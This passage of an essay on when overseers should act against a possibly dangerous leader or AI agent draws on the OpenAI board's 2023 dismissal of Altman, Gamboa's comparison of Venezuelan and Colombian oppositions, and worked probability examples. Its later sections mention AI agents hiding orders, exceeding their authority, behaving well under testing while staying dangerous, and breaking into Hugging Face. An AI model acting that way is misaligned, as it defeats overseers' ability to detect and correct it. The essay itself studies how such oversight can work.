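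Even a well-prepared board might have lost. Employees had billions of dollars in shares that depended on the company staying together, and Microsoft might have backed Altman whatever the directors told it. But if the directors had asked Murati and she had refused, they would at least have known they weren't ready, and could have tried a smaller step first, such as an outside inquiry.

### Venezuela and Colombia

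A failed move can also leave the overseers weaker. Hugo Chávez became president of Venezuela in 1999 and Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in 2002. Both won fair elections, then tried to weaken the courts and the legislature and to stay in office beyond a second term. Only Chávez succeeded. Drawing on 88 interviews and archival research, Gamboa argues in *Opposition at the Margins* (2017) that their opponents' methods explain much of the difference.

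Gamboa separates the methods of a president's opponents from their goals. Opponents can work through courts, elections and the legislature, or outside them with strikes, boycotts and coups. Their goal can be moderate, such as blocking one reform, or radical, which here means removing the president before the term ends. Gamboa argues that opponents harm their own side most when they pursue a radical goal from outside the institutions, because this gives the president a better excuse for repression and loses them sympathy at home and abroad.

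Chávez's opponents tried this three times.

| Move | What they hoped for | What they lost |
|---|---|---|
| Coup, April 2002 | Chávez's immediate removal | Their influence in the army, after Chávez demoted or forced out about 200 officers |
| General strike, from December 2002 | His resignation | The state oil company, where he replaced about 18,000 employees with loyalists |
| Election boycott, 2005 | His loss of legitimacy | All their seats in the National Assembly, though polls suggested they could have won about 30% |

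Chávez's approval rose from 35% before the coup to 45% two months after it. Once the opposition had no seats, the assembly passed government bills in an average of 37 days instead of 217. In 2009 a referendum removed the limit on his re-election.

Uribe's opponents started with fewer seats than Chávez's opponents had, about a quarter of Congress, and Uribe was far more popular. They mostly used procedure to delay him. When his supporters introduced a bill in August 2008 for a referendum on a third term, opponents demanded roll-call votes on almost everything and once called for a minute of silence for a dead colleague. The bill took 13 months to get through Congress. Meanwhile, opponents collected evidence that its organisers had broken spending limits, and several corruption scandals damaged Uribe's image. The Constitutional Court struck the bill down three months before the 2010 election,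 which left him no time to try again.

Some invented numbers show why the Venezuelan failures did so much damage. Suppose overseers have a 40% chance of success if they move now and a 50% chance if they wait. If a failed attempt leaves them only a 10% chance the second time, moving now and then trying again works in 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 46%, of cases, so they should wait. If they keep their positions after a failure and still have a 50% chance later, moving now and then trying again works in 70% of cases. The manufacturer's engineers face a similar risk if they sabotage the agent without permission and fail, because the finance chief could then take away their passwords.

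One objection is that the two countries differed in more than their oppositions. In *Gamboa, Laura. Resisting Backsliding*, a review of Gamboa's later book on the subject, Revelo-Rebolledo (2023) points out that it was the Constitutional Court that stopped Uribe. Without an independent and powerful court, he would have been re-elected however moderate his opponents were. Revelo-Rebolledo also thinks the book says too little about why oppositions choose the methods they do. If Venezuelans turned to strikes because they trusted their courts less, the weakness of the courts may explain both the strikes and the outcome.

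Gamboa partly accepts this, saying in an interview with Gultasli, *By the Time the Authoritarian Threat Becomes Evident, It's Usually Too Late*, that Colombia's court had a legitimacy that Venezuela's lacked before Chávez changed the constitution. But the Colombian opposition also recorded procedural violations, which gave the judges the narrow grounds they needed to rule against a very popular president. Rising oil prices also helped Chávez by letting him spend more on social programmes from 2003. Two countries are too few to separate all these causes, but the Venezuelan losses are hard to attribute to the court and oil alone, because several of them followed directly from the failed moves.

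None of this justifies waiting, because moderate methods work best early. Gamboa also says that by 2015, courts and elections alone would not have worked in Venezuela, because the government had captured them. Those who raise the alarm first may therefore be right about when to act, even when they choose the wrong method.

### Judging the timing afterwards

People usually judge a move by what happened next, which is unfair to those who moved early. Suppose 1,000 companies face the situation in the earlier three-date example, where 20% of agents are dangerous and the best plan is to act on the first warning. They all follow that plan.

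| What happens | Companies |
|---|---|
| They stop a dangerous agent | 112 |
| They withdraw a harmless agent | 160 |
| They act against a dangerous agent and fail | 48 |
| They get no warning, and the agent is dangerous | 40 |
| They get no warning, and the agent is harmless | 640 |

Outsiders can't tell the first two groups apart, because in all 272 cases a company gave up a useful system and nothing bad happened. Critics can call every one of these cases a panic, and they can say that the company should have acted sooner in the 88 cases where a dangerous agent stayed unrestrained, even though every company made the best choice it could with what it knew.

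An early move that succeeds also prevents the events that would have shown it was necessary. Gamboa met this problem when studying Colombia, where people assumed that Uribe was never going to succeed because he didn't. Overseers of an AI system can preserve some evidence by keeping the agent's records and a sealed copy of the agent. Outside testers can then look for hidden orders or give the copy opportunities to exceed its authority. A patient agent may still behave well in those tests, so a clean result would not show that the move was a mistake.

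A fairer test is based on what the overseers knew at the time or could easily have found out. It compares the move with their other options, using the chances of success they could reasonably have estimated then. The same test applies to every earlier date on which they did nothing. Later events don't count, so the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 can't show that the directors were right to dismiss Altman in 2023, and the company's growth since the dismissal can't show that they were wrong.

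By this test, the Venezuelan coup of April 2002 was a mistake even setting aside that it overthrew an elected president. Its leaders could not know that Chávez would win the right to unlimited re-election seven years later, and many people, including some of his supporters, expected him not to last. They did know that 58% of Venezuelans disapproved of him. They had at least a third of the assembly and allies in the courts, and the constitution already provided for a referendum on removing a president, so they had little reason to risk everything on one attempt.

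The leaders of the coup against Chávez held power for two days. They closed the assembly and canceled the constitution without negotiating with his moderate supporters, which foreseeably split their own side and brought his followers onto the streets.

By this test, the opposition also made a mistake in 1999. When Chávez called an election for an assembly to write a new constitution, the opposition parties put up candidates without coordinating, as Somer and McCoy describe, and won only 5% of the seats. A commission made up mostly of his supporters then dismissed judges and members of congress and named their replacements. The parties had much weaker evidence against Chávez in 1999 than in 2002, but they needed very little to justify a joint list of candidates, because it would have done no harm if he had turned out to be an ordinary president. With a joint list, they might still have lost,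 but they would probably have won more than 5% of the seats.
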